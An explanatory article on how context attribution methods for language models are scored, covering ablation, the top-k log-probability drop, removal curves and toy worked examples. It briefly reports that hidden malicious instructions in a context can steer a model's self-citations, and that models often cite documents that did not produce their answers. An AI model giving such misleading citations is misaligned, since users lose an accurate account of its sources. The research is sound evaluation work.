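# Evaluating the accuracy of context attribution methods

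## What a context attribution score claims

Context attribution is the task of tracing something a language model wrote back to the parts of its input that led to it. Assistants such as ChatGPT often answer from documents as well as from what the model learned in training. For example, a search assistant fetches web pages and gives their text to the model along with the user's question, and the model uses both to write an answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The text supplied with the question is the *context*. After the model answers, a context attribution method gives each piece of the context a numerical score for its contribution to the answer.

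One use of attribution scores is debugging wrong answers. Google's AI Overviews once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a joke comment from Reddit had ended up in the context, a case that *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses to motivate its method. An engineer debugging that answer wants the comment to get the highest score. But a method will return scores for any context and any answer, whether or not they mean anything, so the scores have to be evaluated. That requires first defining what a score is meant to measure.

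### Sources and scores

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the task and gave it a definition that several later papers adopt. The context is divided into $d$ pieces, called *sources*, $s_1,\dots,s_d$. A context attribution method is a function that takes the sources and returns a real number for each, meant to reflect how important that source was to the answer. A source can be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a single word, depending on what the user needs. The paper's experiments mostly use sentences, so $d$ can be large. The Wikipedia articles in TyDi QA, a question-answering dataset, average 166 sentences, and the longest has 872.

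Asked to name a musician with a 2011 solo album who had also worked with the band King Crimson, the model Llama-3-8B answered with Steven Wilson and his album "Grace for Drowning". The attribution method ContextCite gave its four highest scores (1.82, 1.79, 1.71 and 1.46) to text about the album, its release date, Wilson's career and the bands he has worked with. For a sentence in a news summary, the top score was 34.3. For an answer about which party the Australian politician Robert Askin represented, it was 0.0391, probably because no single sentence made much difference to what the model wrote. A score of 1.8 therefore means little on its own, and is useful when compared with the scores of other sources for the same answer.

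### The probability of an answer

Most of these methods, and most of the tests of them, rest on one quantity, the probability that the model gives to the answer. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. The probability of a whole answer $R = r_1,\dots,r_T$ to a query $Q$ with context $C$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

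$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

Anyone who can run the model and see its token probabilities can compute the probability of an answer, even one the model did not just write. An experimenter can therefore change the context, feed it back in with the original answer word for word, and measure how probable that answer is now. To attribute one sentence from a longer answer, the experimenter multiplies only the probabilities of that sentence's tokens and treats the earlier part of the answer as given.

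People usually work with the logarithm of this product, partly because the product for a long answer can be too small for a computer to store accurately. An answer of only 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.000027. The logarithm avoids the problem by turning the product into a sum, here about −10.5. More importantly, a difference between two logarithms measures a ratio, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 counts as much as a fall from 0.0008 to 0.0004 (both are $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$). This makes long and short answers easier to compare, but it also means that a large drop in log-probability can describe a change no user would notice, if the answer was very unlikely to begin with.

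### Causing a statement and supporting it

MIT's *Citation tool offers a new approach to trustworthy AI-generated content* (2024) gives the example of an assistant that is asked how many parameters GPT-4o has. The assistant searches the web, finds an article which says that GPT-4, an older model with a similar name, has 1 trillion parameters, and replies that GPT-4o has 1 trillion. The sentence about GPT-4 caused the reply, since the assistant would presumably have written something else without it. But the sentence doesn't support the reply, because it is about a different model.

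Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) named the two relations in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. *Contributive* attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce a statement, while *corroborative* attribution identifies the sources that support the statement, whether or not the model used them. They mainly had training data in mind for the contributive kind. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the distinction to the context and chose to study causes. For the misread article, a corroborative method might return nothing, since nothing in the context supports the reply. A contributive method should return the sentence about GPT-4, which a person needs to see to correct the error.

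Worledge and colleagues' formal definitions also reflect this difference. An *evaluator* takes a statement and a source and returns a number for how far the source counts as an attribution of the statement. For support, the evaluator can be a test of whether the source implies the statement (entailment), which doesn't involve the model. For cause, the evaluator is counterfactual and depends on the model. For example, two models could receive the same page and write the same sentence, one by copying and the other from memory. The page supports both sentences equally well, but it caused only the copied one.

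That second model is an example of support without cause. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which a model is asked for the capital of Germany. The model answers "Berlin" from memory, then cites a document in the context that matches its answer. The citation is correct because the document says the same thing, but the document played no part in producing the answer. Up to 57% of the citations in the paper's experiments had this defect.

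Whether a method is accurate depends on which question its scores are meant to answer. A method that gives its top score to the GPT-4 sentence is right if the question is what caused the reply, but wrong if the question is what supports it. Annotators can judge support by carefully reading just the statement and the source, which is how they produce *gold evidence*, the sources they mark as supporting an answer. But they can't tell from reading alone what a particular model relied on. In the ordinary case, where a model reads a fact it didn't know and repeats it correctly, the same sentence both causes and supports the reply, so it is easy to forget that the two questions are different.

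Even "contributed" is ambiguous. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes whether a source's *text* contributes from whether the *knowledge* it carries does. If the model already has the fact from training, deleting the sentence that states it may change nothing. The text then contributed little, even though the answer depended on the knowledge it contains. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller want a good method to give such a sentence a high score, while someone who defines contribution as the effect of the text would want a low one. A method has to output a number, so it can't leave the definition open.

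### The methods

Several families of methods work by removing text. *Leave-one-out* deletes each source in turn and scores it by how much the answer's log-probability falls. This takes one pass through the model for each source, plus one for the full context. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) approximates these scores, sometimes more than 300 times faster, by reusing stored computation, discarding unpromising paragraphs early and using a smaller model in place of the large one. ContextCite instead deletes random subsets of the sources and fits a *linear surrogate*, a weighted sum that predicts the answer's probability (on a log-odds scale) from which sources are present. The weights are the scores. ContextCite pushes most of them to zero, on the grounds that a few sources usually explain a statement. In one example, 32 of these random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

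The *Shapley value* of a source is the average effect of adding it to the context, taken over every order in which the sources can be added one at a time. The number of orders grows very quickly with the length of the context, so in practice people estimate the value from a sample of orders. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines Shapley values with a nearest-neighbour search to score single tokens, for users who care about one name or number in the answer. TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues, searches for the $K$ most important texts. It divides the context into $2K$ groups, scores the groups, keeps the best $K$, splits those in half and repeats until each group holds a single text.

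Other methods use values from inside the model during a normal run. *Attention weights* are internal numbers that govern how much each earlier token feeds into the next one. One natural method is to average them over each source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which also uses attention weights but learns how much to count each of the model's many attention components by training on the measured effects of deletions. *Gradient* methods measure how sharply the answer's log-probability responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent a source's tokens.

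*Text similarity* compares each source with the answer, using a separate model that turns text into vectors. Its scores would be the same whichever model wrote the answer, so it can identify the sources that caused the answer only when those sources also resemble it. The last method is to ask the model to add *its own citations*. This takes little compute, but Wang and colleagues show that malicious instructions hidden in the context can steer the citations to the wrong text. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) traces the decision to cite inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and finds that it relies heavily on shallow cues, such as the same name appearing in both the document and the question.

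### A worked example

A very small case makes it easier to see what each test rewards. The context consists of three sentences, A, B and C. The probability of the model's answer depends on which of them are present:

| Sentences present | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.40 |
| B only | 0.10 |
| Neither A nor B | 0.05 |

Adding or deleting C never changes the probability. A multiplies it by eight whether or not B is present, and B doubles it whether or not A is present. The two effects therefore add on the logarithmic scale, but not in raw probability, where A raises the probability by 0.70 with B present and by only 0.35 without it. The 0.05 in the last row is the probability that the model produces this answer without the context.

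Three methods score the sentences:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Method 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Method 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Method 1 ranks the sentences correctly. Method 2 correctly gives C no credit but ranks B above A. Method 3 correctly ranks A first but puts C, which is useless, above B. Which of these two errors is worse depends on the test, and the probabilities alone don't settle it.

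### The missing record

The table of probabilities is about as much as anyone could hope to know about this toy model from the outside, but it describes only what happens when text is removed. It doesn't record what the model did with A and B when it produced the answer, and nobody has such a record for real models either.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, point out that when a document overlaps with the training data, a model can read the text from the context or recall it from memory, and the output looks the same. They can detect traces of a document's presence in the training data by comparing the model's internal states with and without the document, but they state that this doesn't certify which source a given answer used.

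Asking a model afterwards whether it used the context doesn't settle whether it did. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer simple factual questions with a one-sentence document in the context, then asked each whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. Before asking the second question, they edited the model's cache, the stored internal state that later tokens draw on. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the report. Swapping in the stored state of the question and answer from another run, with identical words but a different document, changed it every time. The report therefore depends on something left over from the answering process, but it remains open whether this encodes actual use of the document or only that a suitable document was available. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), which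 grades models on such reports, has to determine separately whether each piece of information influenced the answer before it can count an omission or a false attribution.

Every way of scoring a context attribution method therefore substitutes something observable for the missing record. The top-k drop uses the fall in the answer's log-probability when the highest-scored sources are removed, and the linear datamodeling score uses the effects of many random deletions. Tests with planted sources use text whose role the experimenter set, and gold evidence relies on human judgements of support. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the wider family of attribution methods, describes the existing measures of faithfulness to the model as not equivalent, so a method's accuracy is always relative to the substitute used.

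## Removing a source and measuring the change

The top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score both use *ablation*, which means removing some sources from the context and measuring how probable the original answer is without them. If the probability falls, the missing sources presumably mattered, but the fall can also come from how the experimenter removed the text, and the two causes aren't always easy to tell apart.

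### One ablation, step by step

Cohen-Wang and colleagues write an ablation as a vector $v$ with one entry per source, where 1 means that the source stays and 0 means that it goes. The measurement has three steps:

1. The model answers the query with the full context, and the experimenter saves the answer $R$.
2. The experimenter removes every source that has a 0 in $v$.
3. The model receives the shortened context, the query and the saved answer, and the experimenter reads off the answer's new probability, token by token:

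$$f(v) = p(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q).$$

In the earlier example with sentences A, B and C, the vector (1, 0, 1) removes only B. The probability of the answer falls from 0.80 to 0.40, a drop of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ in log-probability. The vector (0, 1, 1) removes only A, and the probability falls to 0.10, a drop of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$.

The model never writes a new answer in step 3. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use it in *The Laws of Context Allocation* to measure the effect of removing whole documents, and point out that it avoids generating text, which is slow. The experimenter also doesn't have to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. However, the measurement doesn't show what the model would have written instead. After a fall from 0.80 to 0.40, the model might now prefer a wrong answer or the same answer in other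 words.

The probabilities of individual tokens show where a drop in an answer's probability comes from. Suppose removing a source changes the probabilities of an answer's three tokens from 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95 to 0.90, 0.10 and 0.95. Their product, the probability of the whole answer, falls by a factor of eight, from 0.684 to 0.0855, entirely because of the second token. Names could easily produce this pattern, because once the first part of a name is given, the rest is easy to predict with or without the context.

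For a single statement, tokens $i$ to $j$ of the answer, the quantity is

$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v), Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

The same run supplies these numbers for every statement in the answer, so scoring ten statements takes little more compute than scoring one. But everything the model wrote before token $i$ stays in place, including any facts it took from the removed source.

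### Deleting, masking and replacing

ContextCite deletes sentences, joins the remaining ones into one string, and gives the model that string as the context. Nothing in the string marks where a sentence was deleted, but all the text after it shifts to earlier positions, and position can affect how a model uses text.

Deleting a sentence can also leave the title of its document in place. Each context in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, consists of several short documents with titles. The ContextCite experiments keep a title as long as at least one sentence of its document remains. After the sentence about an album is removed, the model may therefore still see the album's name in the title. Removing the document's last remaining sentence also removes the title, and the effect of removing both is attributed to that sentence.

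In AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the source in the text but block attention to its tokens in every layer and attention head. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) also uses masking, because deletion would shift the positions of the other tokens and require tokenizing the text again. The mask has to hide the source from the rest of the context as well as from the answer. A language model builds its internal representation of each token from the tokens before it, so if a sentence is hidden only from the answer, the representations of later sentences will still contain some of its content, which can affect the answer.

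A third option is to replace the source with placeholders, such as "unknown" tokens. This also preserves positions, but whether a model can handle placeholders depends on its training. BERT and RoBERTa, two older models, were trained to fill in blanks, so they saw mask tokens during training. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed random tokens from these models' inputs in five ways. Mask tokens and attention masking reduced accuracy the least. Deletion reduced accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than attention masking when RoBERTa classified sentences from film reviews.

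Placeholders can be a poor choice for models trained to predict the next token, as most chat assistants are. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested GPT-2, an early model of this kind, on the same film-review dataset, using attention weights to pick important words and comparing them with random sets of words. The same picked words beat the random sets 59.8% of the time under deletion, but only 12.9% of the time with "unknown" placeholders.

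### Sentences that need their neighbours

Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the remaining sentences. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a context says that John lives in Boston, then that Charlie lives in New York, and then that "he sometimes visits San Francisco." The word "he" refers to Charlie, but would refer to John if the middle sentence were removed.

Suppose the model had answered that Charlie visits San Francisco. The probability of that answer should fall if we remove the New York sentence, even though that sentence doesn't mention San Francisco. This is defensible, since the model needed the sentence to work out who "he" was. A bigger problem is that removing the sentence also creates a new claim, that John visits San Francisco, and an answer about John could change just because of that. Attention masking doesn't obviously help, because "he" can no longer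 attend to "Charlie" but can still attend to "John".

### Statements that follow from earlier ones

A statement in a model's answer can depend on an earlier statement in the same answer. Suppose the context gives a man's year of birth and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the source should make the first sentence much less probable. It may barely affect the second, because the procedure keeps the first sentence fixed and the model can still use the birth year in it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues list this as a way for ContextCite to fail, since it may attribute the age to no source even though the age depends on the context.

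Scoring the two sentences together restores the dependence, because the log-probability of the pair is the log-probability of the first plus that of the second given the first. But the user can no longer tell from the score which sentence needed the source.

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reasoning often restates the facts needed for the answer, so removing the original source while keeping the reasoning may change very little. In the AT2 work, Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat parts of the reasoning as sources alongside the context. This can identify which part of the reasoning a conclusion depends on, but not where that part came from.

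Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover the missing link by chaining scores together. For each generated statement they score everything that came before it, both prompt and earlier output, then set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. Influence then flows along the chain. For example, say the birth statement gets 0.8 of its weight from the birth-year source and 0.2 from another source. The age statement gets 0.9 from the birth statement and 0.05 directly from each source. The total influence of the birth-year source on the age is then

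$$0.05 + 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.77,$$

where the direct score alone would be 0.05. With all the weights in a matrix $A$, the sum over every possible chain is $A(I-A)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Tests of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on multi-step tasks showed average gains in faithfulness of up to 40%. The approach assumes that influence passes along linearly, and it discards evidence against a statement. Walker and Ewetz present it as an abstraction, not a description of what the model computes internally.

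### Text unlike anything the model has seen

Another objection is that a model may behave oddly on shortened text simply because the text is unlike the data the model learned from. Researchers call such an input *out of distribution*.

An influential version of the objection comes from image recognition. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each picture with an average colour. The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new classifiers trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was evidently still there, so most of the original fall came from the altered pictures being unlike those the standard classifier was trained on.

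They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the useless ones first. When they removed the top-ranked features without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained it, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

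Retraining has problems too. It produces a different model from the one whose behaviour needed explaining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, and *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the procedure has a bias related to how blurry an attribution is. It is also impractical for context attribution, where the user wants to know about one answer from one large model, because retraining that model for every way of removing text would take far too much computation.

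Hase and colleagues also worry about testing a model on unfamiliar inputs, but they reject Hooker's argument. They say the cause of a drop is clear when there is a single trained model, because the experimenter replaced some features and the prediction changed. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar, they say, is asking about a different model. They object instead that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends partly on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, while people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data.

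Their remedy is to add inputs with most of the tokens removed to the original training data. This lowered accuracy on intact inputs by 0.7 points on average and raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points. One of their measures is how much confidence a model loses when the selected tokens are removed. On this measure, a simple random search for such tokens scored up to 24 points lower on the models with the extra training, so a good part of the original scores apparently came from the models' unfamiliarity with altered inputs.

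Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured the problem in Gemma-2b, a small language model. They altered the highest-scored words in film-review sentences and counted a result as out of distribution if the model found it more surprising than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of the model with extra training on this task, the share never exceeded 2.3%. For the ordinary instruction-tuned version, it depended on both the removal method and the attribution method that had chosen the words:

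| Treatment of the chosen words | Gradient norm | Erasure | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase them | 19.9% | 32.8% | 81.4% |
| Set attention to them to zero | 80.9% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Replace with a mask token | 94.8% | 93.3% | 98.5% |
| Replace with an "unknown" token | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Have another model (Pythia-1.4B) rewrite them | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Erasure is leave-one-out with words as sources, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a linear surrogate. The first row is the most worrying for comparing attribution methods. The disturbance to the model ranges from 20% to 81%, so it does not cancel out when methods are compared, and a method could score well partly by choosing words whose removal garbles the sentence. The effect is probably milder for whole sentences in a long article, because the article still reads normally without one of them. It may be stronger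 for the random ablations behind the linear datamodeling score, which often remove about half the sentences at once.

The fluent rewrites in the last row avoid the strangeness, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that they also gave more consistent rankings of attribution methods than the cruder treatments did. But a rewrite replaces the old content with new content, so changing an album's release date from 2011 to 2009 tests how the model responds to contrary evidence rather than to missing evidence.

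A simpler reply is to compare each removal with random removals of the same size. Basu and Chakraborty do this for seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They keep the top-scored 20% of the tokens, remove the rest, and measure how much of the original prediction survives. This is the reverse of the top-k drop, which removes the top sources. They repeat the measurement with 50 random sets of equal size and report the share of these sets that the chosen tokens beat. Under deletion, the chosen tokens did worse than random in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method.

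Basu and Chakraborty also ran the tests by replacing tokens with words from other examples instead of deleting them. For one Llama 3.2 model on a task about whether one sentence implies another, attention weights beat 86.4% of random sets under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's result rose from 71.3% under deletion to 91.8% under replacement. Across 28 comparisons that used attention weights, switching the removal method moved 5 across the paper's threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting results from at least two removal methods and treating any disagreement as uncertainty about the explanation.

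This seems like good advice for context attribution too, although their tests involved classification and single tokens. Random removals correct for damage that any removal of that size would do, but not for damage specific to the chosen words, which the differences in the table suggest. When the sources are sentences, the random set should match the chosen one in length as well as number, since removing five long sentences takes away more text than removing five short ones.

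### Words, sentences and documents

Removing a smaller source is more likely to distort the remaining text. For example, deleting "not" from "the drug did not help" leaves a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

Word-level measurements also vary more from one model to another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compares how different models respond to the same ablations on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The paper's measure of agreement between models was 0.451 for removing sentences and 0.168 for removing single words. Nearly all of the decline came from lower agreement about which direction a removal pushed the answer. Models may really rely on different words, or one word may usually matter so little that its measured effect is mostly noise.

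Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried using individual words as sources, including for questions about passages that describe American football games. ContextCite still matched or beat the other methods they tested, but its linear datamodeling scores were lower than with sentences. They suggest that this is because a statement may depend on many words at once, and because words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do, so a weighted sum describes their effects less well. Using words does make the attributions more precise. For one answer about a kicker's field goals, the highest-scoring word was "26", the length of a kick in yards.

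At the other extreme, removing a whole document also removes its title and rarely leaves a pronoun without its antecedent, but the score doesn't show which sentence mattered. Adding up the scores of a document's sentences doesn't always give the document's score. It does for A and B in the earlier example (2.08 + 0.69 = 2.77, the drop from removing both), because neither changes the other's effect. The sum will generally be wrong when two sentences are copies, or when one explains who "he" is in the other.

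The number of documents in the context also affects the score. Liu and colleagues found that measured reliance on documents shrinks as their number grows, with an elasticity of −0.68. Taken at face value, this means that doubling the number of documents cuts the effect by nearly 40%, so the same document can score much lower in a context of forty documents than in a context of five.

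## The drop in answer probability when top-scored sources are removed

If a method's scores are right, removing its highest-scored sources should make the original answer much less likely. The *top-k drop* puts a number on this. The experimenter chooses a number $k$, removes the $k$ sources with the highest scores, and measures how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Let $\tau$ be the attribution method and $v_{\text{top-}k}(\tau)$ the ablation vector that removes its $k$ highest-scored sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the drop as

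$$\text{Top-}k\text{-drop}(\tau) = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v_{\text{top-}k}(\tau)), Q).$$

A larger drop is better. The test uses the scores only to choose which sources to remove, so it can compare methods whose scores have different units, such as attention weights and Shapley values.

In the example with sentences A, B and C, Methods 1 and 3 score A highest. At $k=1$, they remove A, which gives a drop of 2.08, while Method 2 removes B, which gives a drop of 0.69. At $k=2$, Methods 1 and 2 remove A and B, which leaves a probability of 0.05 and a drop of $\ln 16 \approx 2.77$. Method 3 removes A and the useless C, so its drop stays at 2.08.

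| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 2.08 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Method 2 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| Method 3 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| Random choice, on average | 0.92 | 1.85 | 2.77 |

Method 3 produces a larger drop than Method 2 at $k=1$ because it finds the most important sentence, but Method 2 produces the larger drop at $k=2$ because it finds the two sentences that matter. The last row gives a baseline for judging these drops. Method 3's drop of 2.08 at $k=2$ is only slightly better than the average of 1.85 for a random pair of sentences.

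### Choosing k

The order of the sources within the top $k$ doesn't affect the drop, so Method 2 ties with Method 1 at $k=2$ despite ranking B above A. The order of the remaining sources doesn't affect it either. A HotpotQA context has 42 sentences on average, so at $k=5$ a method could rank the sixth most important sentence last and still get the same drop. The test also doesn't reward a method for identifying evidence against the answer. A good method should give a negative score to a sentence that contradicts what the model wrote, but that sentence is then unlikely to be in the top $k$, so the test doesn't check its score.

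The ranking of real methods can also change with $k$. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) introduced CAMAB in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*. CAMAB uses the results of earlier ablations to decide which subset of sources to try next. They compared it with KernelSHAP on HotpotQA, allowing each method 100 calls to the model per answer. CAMAB had the larger drop at $k=1$ (0.526 against 0.520), but KernelSHAP had the larger drop at $k=3$ (0.704 against 0.693) and $k=5$ (0.747 against 0.730). The gaps are small, but reporting only one value of $k$ would have hidden the change in ranking.

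A sensible $k$ depends on how many sources an answer relies on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it alone changed a statement's probability by a factor of at least two. News summaries and answers to Google search queries often had few relevant sources even when the context was long, which is a reason to keep $k$ small.

The effect of $k$ varies by task, though. In another test by Pan and colleagues, with 40 calls per answer, raising $k$ from 1 to 5 increased CAMAB's drop by 38% on HotpotQA and nearly tripled it on CNN DailyMail news summaries. A HotpotQA answer seems to depend mostly on one or two sentences, while a summary draws on more of the article.

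The same $k$ can also mean very different amounts of text. Five sentences are about 15% of an average CNN DailyMail article but 3% of an average TyDi QA article. If the sources are single tokens, removing five of them may delete little more than a name.

### Leave-one-out and the best possible drop

At $k=1$, exact leave-one-out always achieves the largest possible drop, because it scores each source by the drop from removing that source alone. Another method can only tie with it, by choosing a source whose removal lowers the probability equally.

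This guarantee ends at $k=2$, because leave-one-out never measures what happens when two sources go together. Suppose an answer follows from sentences P and Q combined, and a third sentence, R, separately makes it more likely:

| Sentences removed | Drop |
|---|---|
| R | 1 |
| P, Q, or both | 2 |
| R together with P, Q, or both | 3 |

Leave-one-out gives P and Q a score of 2 each and R a score of 1, so at $k=2$ it removes P and Q. The drop is only 2, because the model can't draw the conclusion without P, and removing Q as well has no further effect. Removing P and R would give a drop of 3.

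Testing every possible set to find the best one is rarely practical. A context of 42 sentences has 850,668 possible sets of five, while leave-one-out needs only 43 passes through the model. There may also be no single ranking that is best at every $k$. For example, if two sentences state the same fact, removing a third sentence may cause the largest drop at $k=1$, while removing both copies causes the largest drop at $k=2$. Papers can therefore show that one method's drop at $k=5$ is larger than another's, but usually not how far either is from the maximum.

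Some evidence suggests that the sources leave-one-out scores highest are often close to the best set. In AttriBoT, Liu and colleagues added up the leave-one-out scores of the sentences in each HotpotQA paragraph and compared the total with the effect of removing the whole paragraph. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97. If effects mostly add up like this, the sources with the largest individual effects also make up nearly the best set. But HotpotQA questions often require combining sentences from different paragraphs, as with P and Q, and a comparison within paragraphs doesn't test that case.

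### Sums and averages

The drop as Cohen-Wang and colleagues define it is a sum over the answer's tokens. A long answer can have a larger drop than a short one simply because it has more tokens that can become less likely. Pan and colleagues instead divide by the number of tokens, $T$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid \text{ABLATE}(C, v_{\text{top-}k}(\tau)), Q)\Big].$$

With 40 calls per answer, CAMAB's average drop on HotpotQA at $k=1$ was 0.521 per token. A drop of that size would sum to 5.21 over a ten-token answer, making the answer about 180 times less likely, and to 20.8 over a forty-token answer, a factor of about a billion. Drops from the two papers therefore can't be compared directly, although both use the name "top-k log-probability drop" and both include HotpotQA. Another difference is that Cohen-Wang and colleagues treat each sentence of an answer separately,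 while Pan and colleagues score the whole answer.

Neither the summed drop in log probability nor the average per token is clearly better. Suppose one token, say a surname, falls in probability from 0.80 to 0.10 and no other token changes. The summed drop is 2.08 whether the answer has three tokens or thirty. The average is 0.69 with three tokens and 0.07 with thirty, even though the user has lost the same piece of information. However, summing gives long answers more influence on a dataset's mean, and a few answers with very large drops can outweigh many ordinary ones.

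For a single answer, methods rank in the same order in both units, because the units differ only by the factor $T$. Over a dataset, the rankings may differ. Suppose method X has a summed drop of 5 on a five-token answer and 10 on a fifty-token answer, while method Y has 2 and 15. Y ranks higher by mean summed drop (8.5 versus 7.5 for X), but X ranks higher by mean drop per token (0.60 versus 0.35 for Y).

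Even after dividing by length, the drop has no fixed scale, because the largest possible drop depends on how much the answer relied on the context. If the model could answer without the context, even a perfect method may get a drop near zero. Removing sources at random at least gives a low reference point. On HotpotQA, Pan and colleagues measured a drop of 0.024 per token at $k=1$ for random removal and 0.521 for CAMAB.

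### Results for ContextCite and AT2

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on TyDi QA, HotpotQA and CNN DailyMail, using up to 1,000 random examples from each. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini wrote the answers. The researchers split each answer into sentences, scored the sources separately for each sentence, measured the drop at $k$ = 1, 3 and 5, and averaged over the sentences. Scoring by sentence matters for summaries because each sentence may come from a different part of the article.

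With 32 ablations per answer, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and text similarity. Using up to 256 ablations could improve it further. Since nothing beats exact leave-one-out at $k=1$, any win over it on this metric must have come at $k=3$ or $k=5$. In these tests, averaged attention was close behind ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but poor on Phi-3-mini, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. ContextCite also outperformed the other methods in further tests with Mistral-7B and, on two of the datasets, with the much larger Llama-3-70B.

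ContextCite weights all ablations equally when fitting its linear surrogate, while KernelSHAP gives most weight to ablations that remove nearly all of the sources or hardly any. When the two weightings were compared, removing the top-scored sources lowered the answer's probability more with equal weighting, especially when there were few ablations to learn from.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported the drop only at $k=5$ for AT2, which learns how much weight to give each attention component. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on 400 examples from each of four datasets (CNN DailyMail, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS MARCO), using either sentences or single tokens as sources. AT2 consistently beat gradients and averaged attention. It did about as well as ContextCite's procedure with a substantial number of ablations, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly.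 Training AT2 on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as training it on the task itself.

These results show that attention weights contain enough information to find influential sources, provided that the method first learns which components to rely on. They don't show how often AT2 finds the single most influential source, since that would require $k=1$. ContextCite and AT2 also have an advantage over attention, gradients and similarity, because both learn from ablations and the test is itself an ablation. That is fair if "contribution" means the effect of removing a source, but it makes the top-k drop less informative about contribution in any other sense.

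### Removal curves

In their work on attribution graphs, Walker and Ewetz avoid choosing $k$ by removing sources until none are left. They replace the prompt's sentences with end-of-text tokens one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and measure the probability of the output after each step. Plotting the probability against the share of the prompt removed gives a curve. A good method makes the curve fall early, so a smaller area under it is better.

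For the three methods in the example, the curves and the areas under them are:

| Sentences removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Method 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Method 3 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The area separates all three methods, which neither $k=1$ nor $k=2$ does alone, but it depends on the scale. In raw probability, Method 3 is nearly as good as Method 1, because little probability is left to lose after the first removal. With log-probabilities, Method 3 would fall exactly halfway between Methods 1 and 2. The area also gives equal weight to every stretch of the curve. In a context of 166 sentences, the first five removals cover only 3% of the horizontal axis, and most of the curve comes from contexts with large parts missing, where the model's behaviour may be unusual.

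Walker and Ewetz report two versions of this test. RISE, which comes from a 2018 method for explaining image classifiers, uses only the area. MAS, from 2024, also checks whether the sizes of the scores match those of the changes in the output. They ran both on four models and three datasets, with five ways of computing the underlying scores. Tracing influence through earlier statements improved the result in all 120 comparisons.

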